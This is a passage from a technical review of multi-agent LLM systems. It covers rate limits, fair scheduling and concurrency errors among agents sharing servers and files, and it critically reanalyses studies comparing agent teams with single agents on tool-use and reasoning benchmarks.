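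The test scenario was also harsher than the incident it imitated: eight of 11 agents failed, compared with three in the real incident. With HiveMind fully switched on, two agents failed in the main test of that scenario and none in the test of its separate methods, so differences of one or two agents mean little. On two real model servers running on local machines, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests instead of refusing them. The researchers were testing their own tool and have not yet tried it at scale on a commercial service.

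When agents on commercial models retried patiently, few calls failed permanently. In the 950 negotiation games in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), software retried rate-limited calls up to ten times, waiting longer each time. Only 20 decisions still failed, all involving the same model. Those games put far less load on the service than 50 coding agents would.

### Fair shares of one server

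Queues prevent refusals, but some agents may wait much longer than others. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure this with an agent's slowdown:

slowdown = (time running on the shared server + time waiting) / time the same work takes alone

Normalised slowdown compares an agent's slowdown with what it would have been under an equal share of the server. If an agent's model calls take 10 minutes alone and 40 minutes on a shared server, its slowdown is 4. If an equal share would have given it half the server throughout, the calls should have taken 20 minutes, so its normalised slowdown is 40 divided by 20, or 2. A value of 1 means that the agent got its equal share.

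Much of the unfairness comes from memory. As a model reads an agent's history, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole history for the next request. Keeping the cache while the agent waits for a tool saves work but takes up memory that other agents need. Lee and colleagues replayed 100 recorded coding sessions, 18 at a time. Keeping the caches cut the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, near the worst case, from 6.6 to 10.7.

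Delays affect short jobs most, since a five-minute wait doubles the time a five-minute job takes but barely affects a two-hour one. Admission control, which makes agents queue before they run, can make this worse. In another test, it reduced interference between running agents but moved the delay to the queue, where the most delayed agents, especially those with short jobs, spent most of their time.

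Lee and colleagues' scheduler, Duru, serves the agent furthest behind its fair share first. It admits an agent that has fallen too far behind even when memory is officially full. Duru cut normalised slowdown at the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4%, while throughput stayed between 91.8% and 127.4% of the best existing system's. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks agents by when each would finish under ideal equal sharing. This requires predicting how much work each agent will need, whereas Duru uses only what has already happened.

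### Lost updates and stale reads

HiveMind doesn't manage files, and even a perfectly fair server can't stop two agents from overwriting each other's work. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that sharing files can cause errors. In a lost update, two agents open the same version of a file, one to speed up a function and the other to fix a bug elsewhere in it. Each saves the whole file, and the second save erases the first agent's work. In a stale read, one agent reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function named "f_A". Meanwhile, another agent renames the function "func_A", and the new code fails. Databases have the same problems, but their operations usually take milliseconds, while an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing.

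*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stale read on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software, while agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of them. A made its list before the trial copy existed, and B copied the faulty version before A repaired it. Both reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty and due to receive live traffic at the next release. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other began. Assigning them separate things to change wouldn't have helped, because A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

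Lyu and colleagues replayed this case with three kinds of control. With locks, an agent that reads something prevents others from changing it until the whole task is done. With optimistic control, agents work freely, but any that relied on outdated information must start again. In the researchers' own method, the agent receives a message describing what has changed and repairs only the work that depended on it.

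| Method | What happened | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | no overlap | 50.2 s | yes |
| No control | B copied the faulty version | 31.8 s | no |
| Locks | deadlock, after which B started again | 53.1 s | yes |
| Optimistic control | B finished, failed the check and started again | 63.7 s | yes |
| Notification | B corrected one setting | 32.8 s | yes |

A deadlock occurs when two agents each hold a lock the other needs, so neither can continue. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they read widely before they change anything.

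Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten pairs of tasks, each run ten times. Without concurrency control, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run and left the agents just 4% faster than working in turn. Optimistic control forced an average of 0.95 restarts per run, and the agents were slower than working in turn while using 83% more tokens. With notification, the agents worked 1.4 times as fast as in turn and used 15% more tokens, though in five of 100 runs an agent misjudged whether the change it was notified about mattered.

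The researchers built every pair of tasks to collide, so the 13% doesn't measure how often ordinary jobs go wrong. Their method also depends on undoing agents' actions. Payments and emails can't be undone, so an agent has to hold them back until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished. *Atomix* (2026) wraps tool calls in transactions, which apply a group of changes completely or not at all, but it has not yet been tested across several machines.

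Random delays help here too, because agents that clash and restart together may well clash again. Brooker (2015) says in *Jitter* that his well-known advice on retries came from looking at optimistic concurrency control.

### Separate working copies

Coding teams often avoid locks by giving each agent its own copy of the code and merging the copies later. Two studies tested this on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries with the working code removed. Agents must rewrite that code to pass the original tests. Both studies used a manager and up to four engineer agents. Separate copies helped in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) but hurt in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

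| Study and model | One agent | Shared folder, with instructions to keep apart | Separate copies | Shared folder, with version checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | not tested | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | not tested | 44.0 | 63.2 |

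The scores are average pass rates. The version checks are Liu and colleagues' own method, STORM. It accepts an agent's change only if none of the files the agent has read have changed since it read them. Otherwise it rejects the change and shows the agent the current contents.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about separate copies. The models differ, and each group was promoting a different method. Liu and colleagues' single agents were also stronger, so a team had less to add. Even the version checks beat a single agent on this average with only one of the three models. They did better with all three when the researchers measured the share of all tests passed, which gives more weight to large libraries.

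Neither study shows that a team is a better use of money than a single agent. In Geng and Neubig's Sonnet runs, the team cost more than four times as much and took more than twice as long.

The studies also disagree about going from four engineers to eight. Scores fell in Geng and Neubig's study but rose in Liu and colleagues'. Even in Liu and colleagues' study, eight engineers produced fewer accepted changes per engineer than four did. Attempted changes rose from 6 to 10.25 per run, but the share accepted at review fell from 81.2% to 67.1%, so accepted changes rose only from about 4.9 to 6.9. The share of first-round tasks that overlapped another agent's files also grew, from 21.7% to 35.1%.

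Merging also misses many conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes conflicts in a program's text, syntax, build and behaviour. Ordinary merge tools check only for text conflicts. *CodeCRDT* (2025) reports 600 trials of a shared editor in which every agent's copy always ends up with the same text, but the agents still produced code with semantic conflicts.

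How often this happens in everyday work is uncertain. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that coding agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code, differ in how often their proposed changes conflict and in how large the conflicts are. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found no earlier research on conflicts between agents' changes that were awaiting approval at the same time. The section on real runs covers the locks and conflicts that some companies have described among their own coding agents.

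### Telling contention from poor reasoning

Contention and poor reasoning can both leave a job unfinished or wrong. In *Position*, Yang and colleagues attribute many apparent failures of coordination to uncontrolled access to shared information. One example is agents submitting work too early, which made up 37.2% of failures on one benchmark. But an agent might submit early because nothing made it wait for the others, or because it wrongly thought the work was complete. The final output often looks the same either way, so an operator needs other measurements to identify the cause.

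The refusal rate is the easiest measure to collect. A 429 error means that the operator's own organisation has hit a limit or increased its traffic too sharply. A 529 means that the service is overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users, according to Anthropic's *HTTP errors*. Running fewer agents should stop the 429s but may do little to reduce the 529s. Responses also report the remaining allowance and when it resets, as AWS's *Rate limits* describes, so an operator can see when a limit is close. If a proxy retries silently, the agents' own records won't show the refusals, so the operator should count them at the proxy.

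Measuring queue time shows whether an agent is slow because it waits longer for each step on a crowded server or because it reasons badly and takes more steps.

The third measurement is completed work per token as the fleet grows, with work counted in units such as jobs finished or tests passed. Suppose five agents finish ten jobs with a million tokens, and ten agents finish 12 similar jobs with two million. The yield has fallen from ten jobs per million tokens to six. If refusals and queue times also rose, contention is the likely cause. Otherwise, the agents are probably duplicating work, spending tokens on messages or breaking one another's changes. In *CodeCRDT*, parallel agents were 11% to 52% faster per character on five of six tasks, but they also wrote more code, so speed per character doesn't measure how much work they completed.

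Stale reads cause no refusals or queues. Signs of them include more rejected changes and code that passes its tests alone but fails after merging. A more direct test is to rerun the same jobs one after another on a quiet service. If they succeed, the overlap probably caused the failures. If they still fail, the cause is probably the agent or its instructions. Repeating the test several times makes the result more reliable, because agents often do different things on the same job.

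Researchers studying how well agents reason often remove the effects of contention from their data. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* excludes rounds in which retries ran out, and Lyu and colleagues discarded and reran any trial that the model provider had slowed down. This is sensible for measuring reasoning or comparing methods, but a fleet of agents on a busy service may do worse than such results suggest.

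## Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents on tasks that use tools

To find out when a team does worse than one agent, researchers give both the same tasks, tools and instructions, and vary only how the agents are organised. Kim and colleagues have done this on a large scale, with four sets of tasks in their first preprint in December 2025 and two more in the April 2026 revision. Their claims also became more modest. In an early version they offered "the first universal equation for agentic systems", but in *Nature Machine Intelligence* they describe their threshold for when to use a team as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

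### Nearly equal conditions

The experiment has 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks. Finance Agent has 50 questions about company finances that would each take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions whose answers an agent must piece together from several websites. WorkBench has 100 office jobs involving calendars, email and customer records, and PlanCraft has 100 crafting jobs from Minecraft. The two later additions are SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs reported on GitHub, and Terminal-Bench, in which they work at a computer's command line. Both are expensive to run, so Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

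Tests on the original four sets used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the main experiments, each team had three agents, plus a fourth to direct them if the arrangement included an orchestrator.

The budgets were not as closely matched as the preprint says. The single agent was supposed to get extra rounds, but the appendix caps it at ten steps per task, while three peers could take 27 steps between them (three agents, three rounds, three steps a round) and the three agents under an orchestrator could take 45. The preprint also reports an equal budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial, but the single agent achieved five times as much success per token as the mixture of orchestrator and peers. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the mixture must have used nearly five times as many tokens.

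Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies these budgets as only approximately matched, and proposes a rule for interpreting unequal comparisons. A team's win is evidence for teamwork only if the single agent could use at least as much as the team did, while failure to win is evidence against it only if the single agent used no more than the team. Here the teams generally used more, so their losses are convincing, but their wins may partly reflect the extra steps. Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens directly, but on reasoning questions rather than tasks that use tools.

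### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average and the mixture took 44.3, so the mixture's coordination overhead was (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2, or 515%.

Efficiency divides the success rate by the relative number of turns:

efficiency = success rate / (team's turns / single agent's turns)

The mixture succeeded on 45.2% of tasks and took 6.15 times as many turns as one agent, so its efficiency, the success rate divided by this ratio of turns, is 0.452/6.15 = 0.074. One agent's efficiency is its success rate, 0.466, because its ratio of turns is 1.

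Error amplification was first defined as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. A value of 2 means the team fails twice as often. The revised preprint calls this the task-level measure and adds a trace-level measure, calculated from the text of the agents' logs.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Success rate | Overhead | Efficiency | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
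| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 0% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 58% | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 47.7% | 263% | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 285% | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Mixture | 44.3 | 45.2% | 515% | 0.074 | 5.1 |

The success rates are averages over the original four task sets. Apart from the independent agents, all the arrangements succeeded about equally often, so most of the differences in efficiency come from the number of turns. The orchestrated team's efficiency is about a quarter of the single agent's, but it didn't necessarily take four times as long, because three agents can work through their turns at the same time.

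### Results by task

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the single agent's success rate on each set of tasks, and the percentage by which three kinds of team did better or worse. The last two rows are averages over the nine models in the preprint's results for those sets.

| Task set | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
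|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

On the finance questions, adding an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the crafting jobs, independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. The mixed team's success rate rose by 73% in relative terms on finance and fell by 39% on crafting. The average change across all six task sets and all four kinds of team was −0.3%, which does not predict the effect on any particular job.

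A single agent had similar success rates on finance, web research and command-line tasks, between 31.8% and 34.9%. A team with an orchestrator nearly doubled the success rate on finance, made no difference on web research and lowered it by a fifth on the command line. The single agent's success rates were too similar to explain these differences, so something else about the tasks must matter at least as much to whether a team helps.

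The number of tools doesn't seem to explain where teams do worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues argue that tool-heavy tasks suffer most from coordination, and Yubin Kim, the lead author, told VentureBeat that single agents are probably better with more than about ten tools. WorkBench, with 16 tools, is the only task set in the study that exceeds that number, and there the peers did slightly better than one agent. Teams lost most on PlanCraft, which has four tools. VentureBeat also mentions an efficiency penalty of two to six times on tool-heavy tasks. In the preprint, that range comes from comparing 0.466 with 0.234 and 0.074, which are averages over all the task sets, not just the tool-heavy ones.

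The preprint gives two inconsistent results for the mixture on WorkBench. One passage puts it 1.2% below a single agent, which would be a success rate of about 62%, and another gives the rate as 21%. The lower figure can't be right if the other averages are. The mixture scored 60.4% on finance and 34.6% on crafting, so with 21% on WorkBench it would have needed about 65% on web research to reach its overall average of 45.2%. Neither a single agent nor the peers averaged more than 35% on web research. The preprint uses the 21% as evidence that mixtures collapse when there are many tools, but it is poor evidence for that.

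### Why finance divides and crafting doesn't

On a finance question, one agent can examine revenue while others examine costs and compare the company with its competitors. One agent's findings don't change the documents the others are reading. An orchestrator can also check the figures against one another before writing an answer. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members communicated made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on finance.

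In a crafting job, each action changes what the next one can use. Suppose the inventory holds five wooden planks and the job is to make a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. Two planks make four sticks, which leaves exactly the three planks needed. If two agents each make sticks, only one plank is left and the job fails. A careful orchestrator can prevent this by letting one agent act at a time, but then the other agents save no time and each handover requires a message. In the diorite wall job described earlier, which was a simple case, an orchestrated team spent its budget on messages, while a single agent finished in three turns.

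According to the preprint, crafting teams do badly because tracking the inventory uses up most of a fixed token budget, leaving too little for useful messages. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that teams used more tokens than single agents. The limit on steps may be a better explanation. An agent under an orchestrator had three steps in each round, so it had to report back and wait for new instructions partway through any longer chain of actions.

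The most surprising result is that the independent agents complete only 17.0% of the crafting jobs, while a single agent completes 56.8%. If three such agents each tried the whole job, and someone could always pick out a successful attempt, the group would complete at least 56.8%, and about 92% if their failures were unrelated. Adding agents can't reduce the number of good attempts, so the low score must come from how this arrangement divides the steps and merges the outputs. The merging step only joins the agents' texts, so the result is little evidence about a design in which several agents each attempt a job and a test chooses among the results.

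Kim and colleagues also gave each task a complexity score from 0 to 1, and suggest that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419. The two scores are almost the same, and the threshold wrongly predicts that teams would do worse on Finance Agent. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much worse teams did on the task, which is what the score is supposed to predict. Kim and colleagues themselves conclude that sequential dependence matters more than complexity. An operator can judge sequential dependence in advance by asking whether one agent could start its part before another has finished.

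### Where the 45% rule comes from

The best-known claim in the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The threshold came from a regression, an equation fitted to all the results, which predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline and various measures of coordination. In the first version, three of its terms involve the number of agents, and the threshold comes from two of them:

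0.063 × *size* − 0.408 × *baseline* × *size*

Here *size* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and *baseline* is the single agent's success rate. The regression measures both in standard deviations from their averages. On these two terms alone, extra agents raise predicted success when 0.408 × *baseline* is less than 0.063, meaning *baseline* is less than 0.154 standard deviations above average. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%.

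That conversion looks slightly off. The average baseline on the first four task sets was 46.6%, so 45% can't be above the average. The calculation also leaves out the third term, which gives larger teams a small credit for duplicated work. More importantly, it holds overhead and message traffic fixed, even though both usually increase as a team grows, so it doesn't estimate the point at which a real team stops being worth having.

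The revised preprint uses all six task sets and applies stricter statistical checks. One check accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six sets, since results from the same set aren't independent evidence. Another accounts for the number of terms in the equation, since one or two of the 19 would probably look significant by chance.

Kim and colleagues report that their finding about baselines passes both checks, and call it their most robust result. But the term that passes is for the baseline alone, and it measures how success in general varies with the baseline. The claim that extra agents help less when the baseline is high depends on the combined term, *baseline* × *size*, which has a p-value of 0.105 under the first check and 0.084 under the second. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually require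 it to be below 0.05. Kim and colleagues call the combined term suggestive. The regression therefore supports the rule only weakly, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the validation test.

### How often the rule was right

For that test, Kim and colleagues applied the rule to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and report that it correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of configurations. The preprint's results cover nine models on each set, or 18 cases (the preprint counts 16). The rule is right in 17 of the 18, or 94%, if "the team" means whichever of the four teams scored highest, a tie counts as no gain, and a baseline of exactly 45% counts as high. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where one agent fixed 65% of the bugs and a team of three peers fixed 70%.

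An operator can't pick the best of four teams after seeing the results, though. Comparing each team separately with the single agent gives 72 comparisons.

| Single agent's success rate | Comparisons | Team did better | Team did no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| 45% or more | 36 | 1 | 35 |

The rule was right in 81% of comparisons overall. Its advice not to use a team above the threshold was right 35 times out of 36, but its advice to use one below the threshold was right only 64% of the time.

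Picking the best of four also makes teams look useful when they aren't. Suppose one agent and four teams each have a 30% chance of completing any task, and each attempts 20 tasks. By luck alone, at least one of the teams will beat the single agent about three times in four. The best team did so in all nine cases below the threshold, which isn't much better than luck would produce. Above the threshold, the best team should also have won about three times in four by luck, but it won only one case in nine, so something more than chance must have lowered those teams' scores.

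Even this evidence comes from two sets of 20 tasks, so few that Kim and colleagues estimate each score could be wrong by about 20 percentage points in either direction. In February 2026 OpenAI also reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since rated the benchmark flawed. Faulty tests lower the scores of both teams and single agents, but they still matter for a rule with a fixed threshold, because an agent that fixes more than 45% of bugs may score below 45%.

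### Whether the gain has to shrink

Some of the pattern behind the rule is arithmetic. If one agent succeeds on a share *S* of tasks, even a perfect team can't achieve a relative improvement of more than (1 − *S*)/*S*. On finance, where the single-agent baseline is 34.9%, the limit is 187%. On crafting, where the baseline is 56.8%, the limit is 76%, so no team could have matched the 81% improvement that the orchestrator achieved on finance. For an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time, the limit is 25%.

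Relative gains can therefore shrink as the baseline rises, even if teams correct the same share of failures. The orchestrated team on finance eliminated about 43% of the single agent's failures. A team that always eliminated 43% of failures would improve a baseline of 35% by about 80%, one of 57% by 33%, and one of 80% by 11%.

But in this example the gain never becomes a loss. Arithmetic can explain why teams help less as the baseline rises, but not why they do harm. To do harm, a team must fail some jobs that one agent would have completed, as the crafting teams did. A higher baseline also means there are more of these jobs to fail. The theoretical model of discussion described earlier works the same way, and its threshold depends on how often a team corrects mistakes and how often it introduces them. There is no reason to expect those rates to be the same for every task, so the threshold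 need not always be 45%.

Chance can produce a similar pattern. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. On a set of 20, it will score 40% or less about a quarter of the time, and 60% or more equally often. A team with the same ability will tend to score near 50%, so using the team will seem to help if the single agent was unlucky and hurt if it was lucky. Because Kim and colleagues use the same score as the baseline and to calculate the gain, some of this effect must be present in their results. Running the single agent twice, with one run to set the baseline and the other to measure the gain, would remove it.

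Finance may be an exception to the 45% rule. In one passage of the preprint, OpenAI's models answer 46.5% of finance questions correctly when working alone, just above the threshold, and 79% with an orchestrator. But another passage gives their baseline as 39%, in which case finance would not be an exception. Xin Liu, a co-author, told VentureBeat that teams remain valuable on jobs that divide naturally, however capable the model is. If he is right, an operator should first ask whether the job divides, and use the 45% rule only when it doesn't.

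### The 17-fold error amplification

In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors by 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. They presented the orchestrator as a safety feature. Readers could easily take the 17.2 figure to mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

Independent agents could not have failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. On the first four task sets, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times the single agent's rate. The revised preprint puts task-level error amplification between 1.1 and 1.3, and states that the 17.2 figure comes from analysing the logs.

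The measure based on logs also conflicts with the study's other findings about errors. The orchestrated team amplified errors 4.4 times by this measure, but it succeeded almost as often as a single agent (46.3% against 46.6%). When Kim and colleagues counted factual errors, independent agents made only 4.6% more than one agent, and teams that communicated made fewer.

In the first version's regression, error amplification did more damage when there were more tools (p = 0.007). In the revised version, the same term has the opposite sign and a p-value of 0.332, so it is no longer evidence of an effect. The journal abstract relies on a different term, which combines error amplification with the baseline. That term has a p-value of 0.030 after the check for six task sets, but it doesn't pass the check for testing 19 terms at once.

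There is still some evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that agents forgot something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases without coordination, and in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator. An orchestrator also reduced logical contradictions. But teams make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or assigning the same work twice. These affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% with the mixture, which has the most complicated rules for who talks to whom. An orchestrator therefore seems to be a useful check on agents that are already working separately, but that isn't a reason to divide the work in the first place.

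### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues hoped that an operator could enter a task's properties into their equation to find out which arrangement to use. The revised equation explained 37.3% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting. The first version, with only four task sets, had explained 51.3%. Replacing the index of general ability with each model's average success as a single agent raised the revised equation's figure to 41.3%.

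The equation did better at picking the best of the five arrangements. It was right for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random guessing. But those configurations came from the same task sets as the data used to fit the equation, and it predicted success rates poorly on a task set that wasn't in that data.

The coordination measures may add less than they appear to. The revised preprint gives each arrangement a single value for each of four measures (overhead, efficiency, message density and error amplification) and uses those values for every task. With five arrangements, each measure has only five different values, and the measures vary together. An arrangement with high overhead might do badly because of the overhead or because of anything else that distinguishes it from the other four.

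Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. All three had the same score on the index of general ability, so the equation made the same predictions for each.

| Model | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for all three | 52.1% | 41.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
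| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the mixture would do best for all three models, but it never did. It also predicted that a single agent would do better than an orchestrated team or a group of peers, but both beat the single agent with every model. Its predictions for orchestrated teams were close, off by four points for Gemini 3 Pro and exactly right for the other two models. But an operator who relied on the equation would have chosen the most expensive arrangement and got a result that was worse than with peers or an orchestrator, or at best the same.

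Kim and colleagues count these results as support for the 45% rule, because the best team outscored a single agent by only 6.7% with GPT-5.2 but by 38.9% and 41.2% with the two Gemini models. The best teams scored between 48% and 50% with all three models, so the gains differ mainly because the single agents' scores differ. This could mean that a team makes up for some of a weaker agent's failings, or that there is a limit on how well any of these systems can search the web. With 100 questions, GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to three more correct answers.

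### Larger, mixed and more recent teams

Kim told VentureBeat that useful team size is currently limited to three or four agents because of the cost of communication, but that better protocols could raise the limit. He was relying on a formula for the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It describes how much a team communicates, whereas Gunther's law describes how quickly a team finishes. It is a weak basis for a limit on team size because Kim and colleagues fitted it to the averages for the arrangements, and those teams had at most four agents. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three peers took 26.1, so the arrangement can matter more than the number of agents.

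A smaller experiment included larger teams, comparing one, three, five, seven and nine agents on two Gemini models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers peaked at a smaller size, and teams with an orchestrator improved little beyond five agents. These results support a limit on team size that depends on the model and how the agents are organised, not a general limit of four.

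Mixing strong and weak models gave little benefit. On BrowseComp-Plus, orchestrated teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed groups of peers scored two points higher. If an operator has to mix models, the weak one should probably direct and the strong one do the work. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five points. With 100 questions, none of those differences is convincing by itself, but all three favoured the same arrangement.

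Some evidence on 2026 models comes from the coding tests described earlier, in which agents rewrote Python libraries. The best teams beat one agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but did slightly worse with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The single agent scored above 45 with all four models, so following the rule would have meant never using a team, which would have been the wrong choice for the two Claude models. The comparison isn't exact, because these scores are average shares of tests passed, not shares of jobs completed. The work is also easy to divide, since different agents can write different files.

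## Comparisons at equal computing budget on reasoning questions

If five agents each answer a question and then revise their answers twice, the team makes 15 model calls. In general, *K* agents working for *T* rounds make about *KT* calls, and the later calls are longer because each agent also reads what the others wrote. *iMAD* (2025) reports that a debating team typically uses three to five times as many tokens as a single agent. Yet researchers have often compared a team's results with those of a single call.

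Reasoning questions are well suited to correcting for that. The agents use no tools, so nearly all their computing goes into text, and researchers can match budgets more closely than Kim and colleagues did on tasks with tools. Most answers are also clearly right or wrong.

### How the baseline decides the answer

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares five debate methods with three single-agent methods on the same questions. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the debate method shown, copies of the model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own.

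| Method | General knowledge | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| One answer, reasoned step by step | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote over several step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

On general knowledge questions, debate scored nine points higher than a single agent's plain answer but six points lower than a single agent prompted with "Let's think step by step". Comparing debate with only the plain answer would suggest that teams help, but would miss that changing the prompt helped more. On competition maths, debate beat all three single-agent methods, though it was only 1.4 points ahead of the vote.

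Across four models and nine sets of questions, no debate method did significantly better than one step-by-step answer in more than 20% of cases.

The early debate papers mostly used weaker comparisons. Debate among language models became popular in 2023, when Yilun Du and colleagues had copies of a model exchange answers, and Tian Liang and colleagues had an "angel" and a "devil" argue in front of a judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, Du's paper didn't compare debate with step-by-step reasoning, and Liang's made that comparison only on a set of trick arithmetic questions that the same paper introduced.

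*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared the early methods on GPT-3.5 and found that debate didn't reliably beat majority voting over samples. With the best settings for each method, Du's form of debate scored 64% on one set of medical exam questions and voting scored 60%, but on another medical set voting scored 78% and debate 73%.

They also found that debate's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Telling the devil to agree with the angel 90% of the time improved accuracy by about 15% on 376 medical exam questions and moved the angel-and-devil method from worst to best on the full exam set. Smit and colleagues conclude that debate may be hard to tune rather than inherently weak. That is possible, but a devil that agrees 90% of the time does little debating, and the 376 questions used for tuning came from the same exam set. More disagreement worked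 better on the trick arithmetic questions, so an operator would need to know the type of question in advance to choose the right setting.

### Debate against a vote

Debate usually ends with a vote, so a team's gain might come from the vote alone. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by counting five agents' votes before any discussion and again afterwards. The early vote always takes less computing, because it uses only the answers that the debate starts from. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions.

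In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averaged results, a single run scored 67.0%, the vote before discussion 74.7%, and the vote after two rounds of debate 71.5%. Voting added nearly eight points, and the discussion then lowered the score by about three. Without the early vote for comparison, debate would have appeared to add 4.5 points.

Almost all of that loss comes from the two sets of maths questions, on which debate scored nearly 11 points below the early vote. On the other five sets, which cover subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, debate and voting were level on average, and both scored about five points higher than a single run. For most of these subjects, the discussion used tokens without helping or hurting accuracy. Continuing the debate for five rounds lowered the overall average for both models.

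Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a model in which an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose seven of an agent's ten balls stand for the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. Whenever it hears a colleague's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If the colleague holds the same beliefs, there is a 70% chance that the share of right balls becomes 8/11 and a 30% chance that it becomes 7/11. The average of these is

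0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

so hearing the colleague moves the agent's belief one way or the other but changes nothing on average. The technical name for such a process is a martingale. In their experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round. The model fits Qwen's arithmetic results less well. After three rounds of debate, the team's vote was right only 67% of the time, although one agent alone scored 81%.

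The result also held with a version of Qwen more than four times as large. On school maths, debate scored 94.0%, voting 94.3%, and a single run 75.7%. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%. But on school maths, a team with roles such as lawyer and economist scored 93.7% in its early vote and 80.3% after debating.

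Changing the rules of debate can help too. When agents that already agreed with the majority kept their answers, Qwen's average after debate rose from 73% to 76%, just short of the 77% from voting. Choi and colleagues reached up to 84% by freezing any agent that gave the right answer. But this requires the answer key, which could instead be used to pick a right answer from the original five answers.

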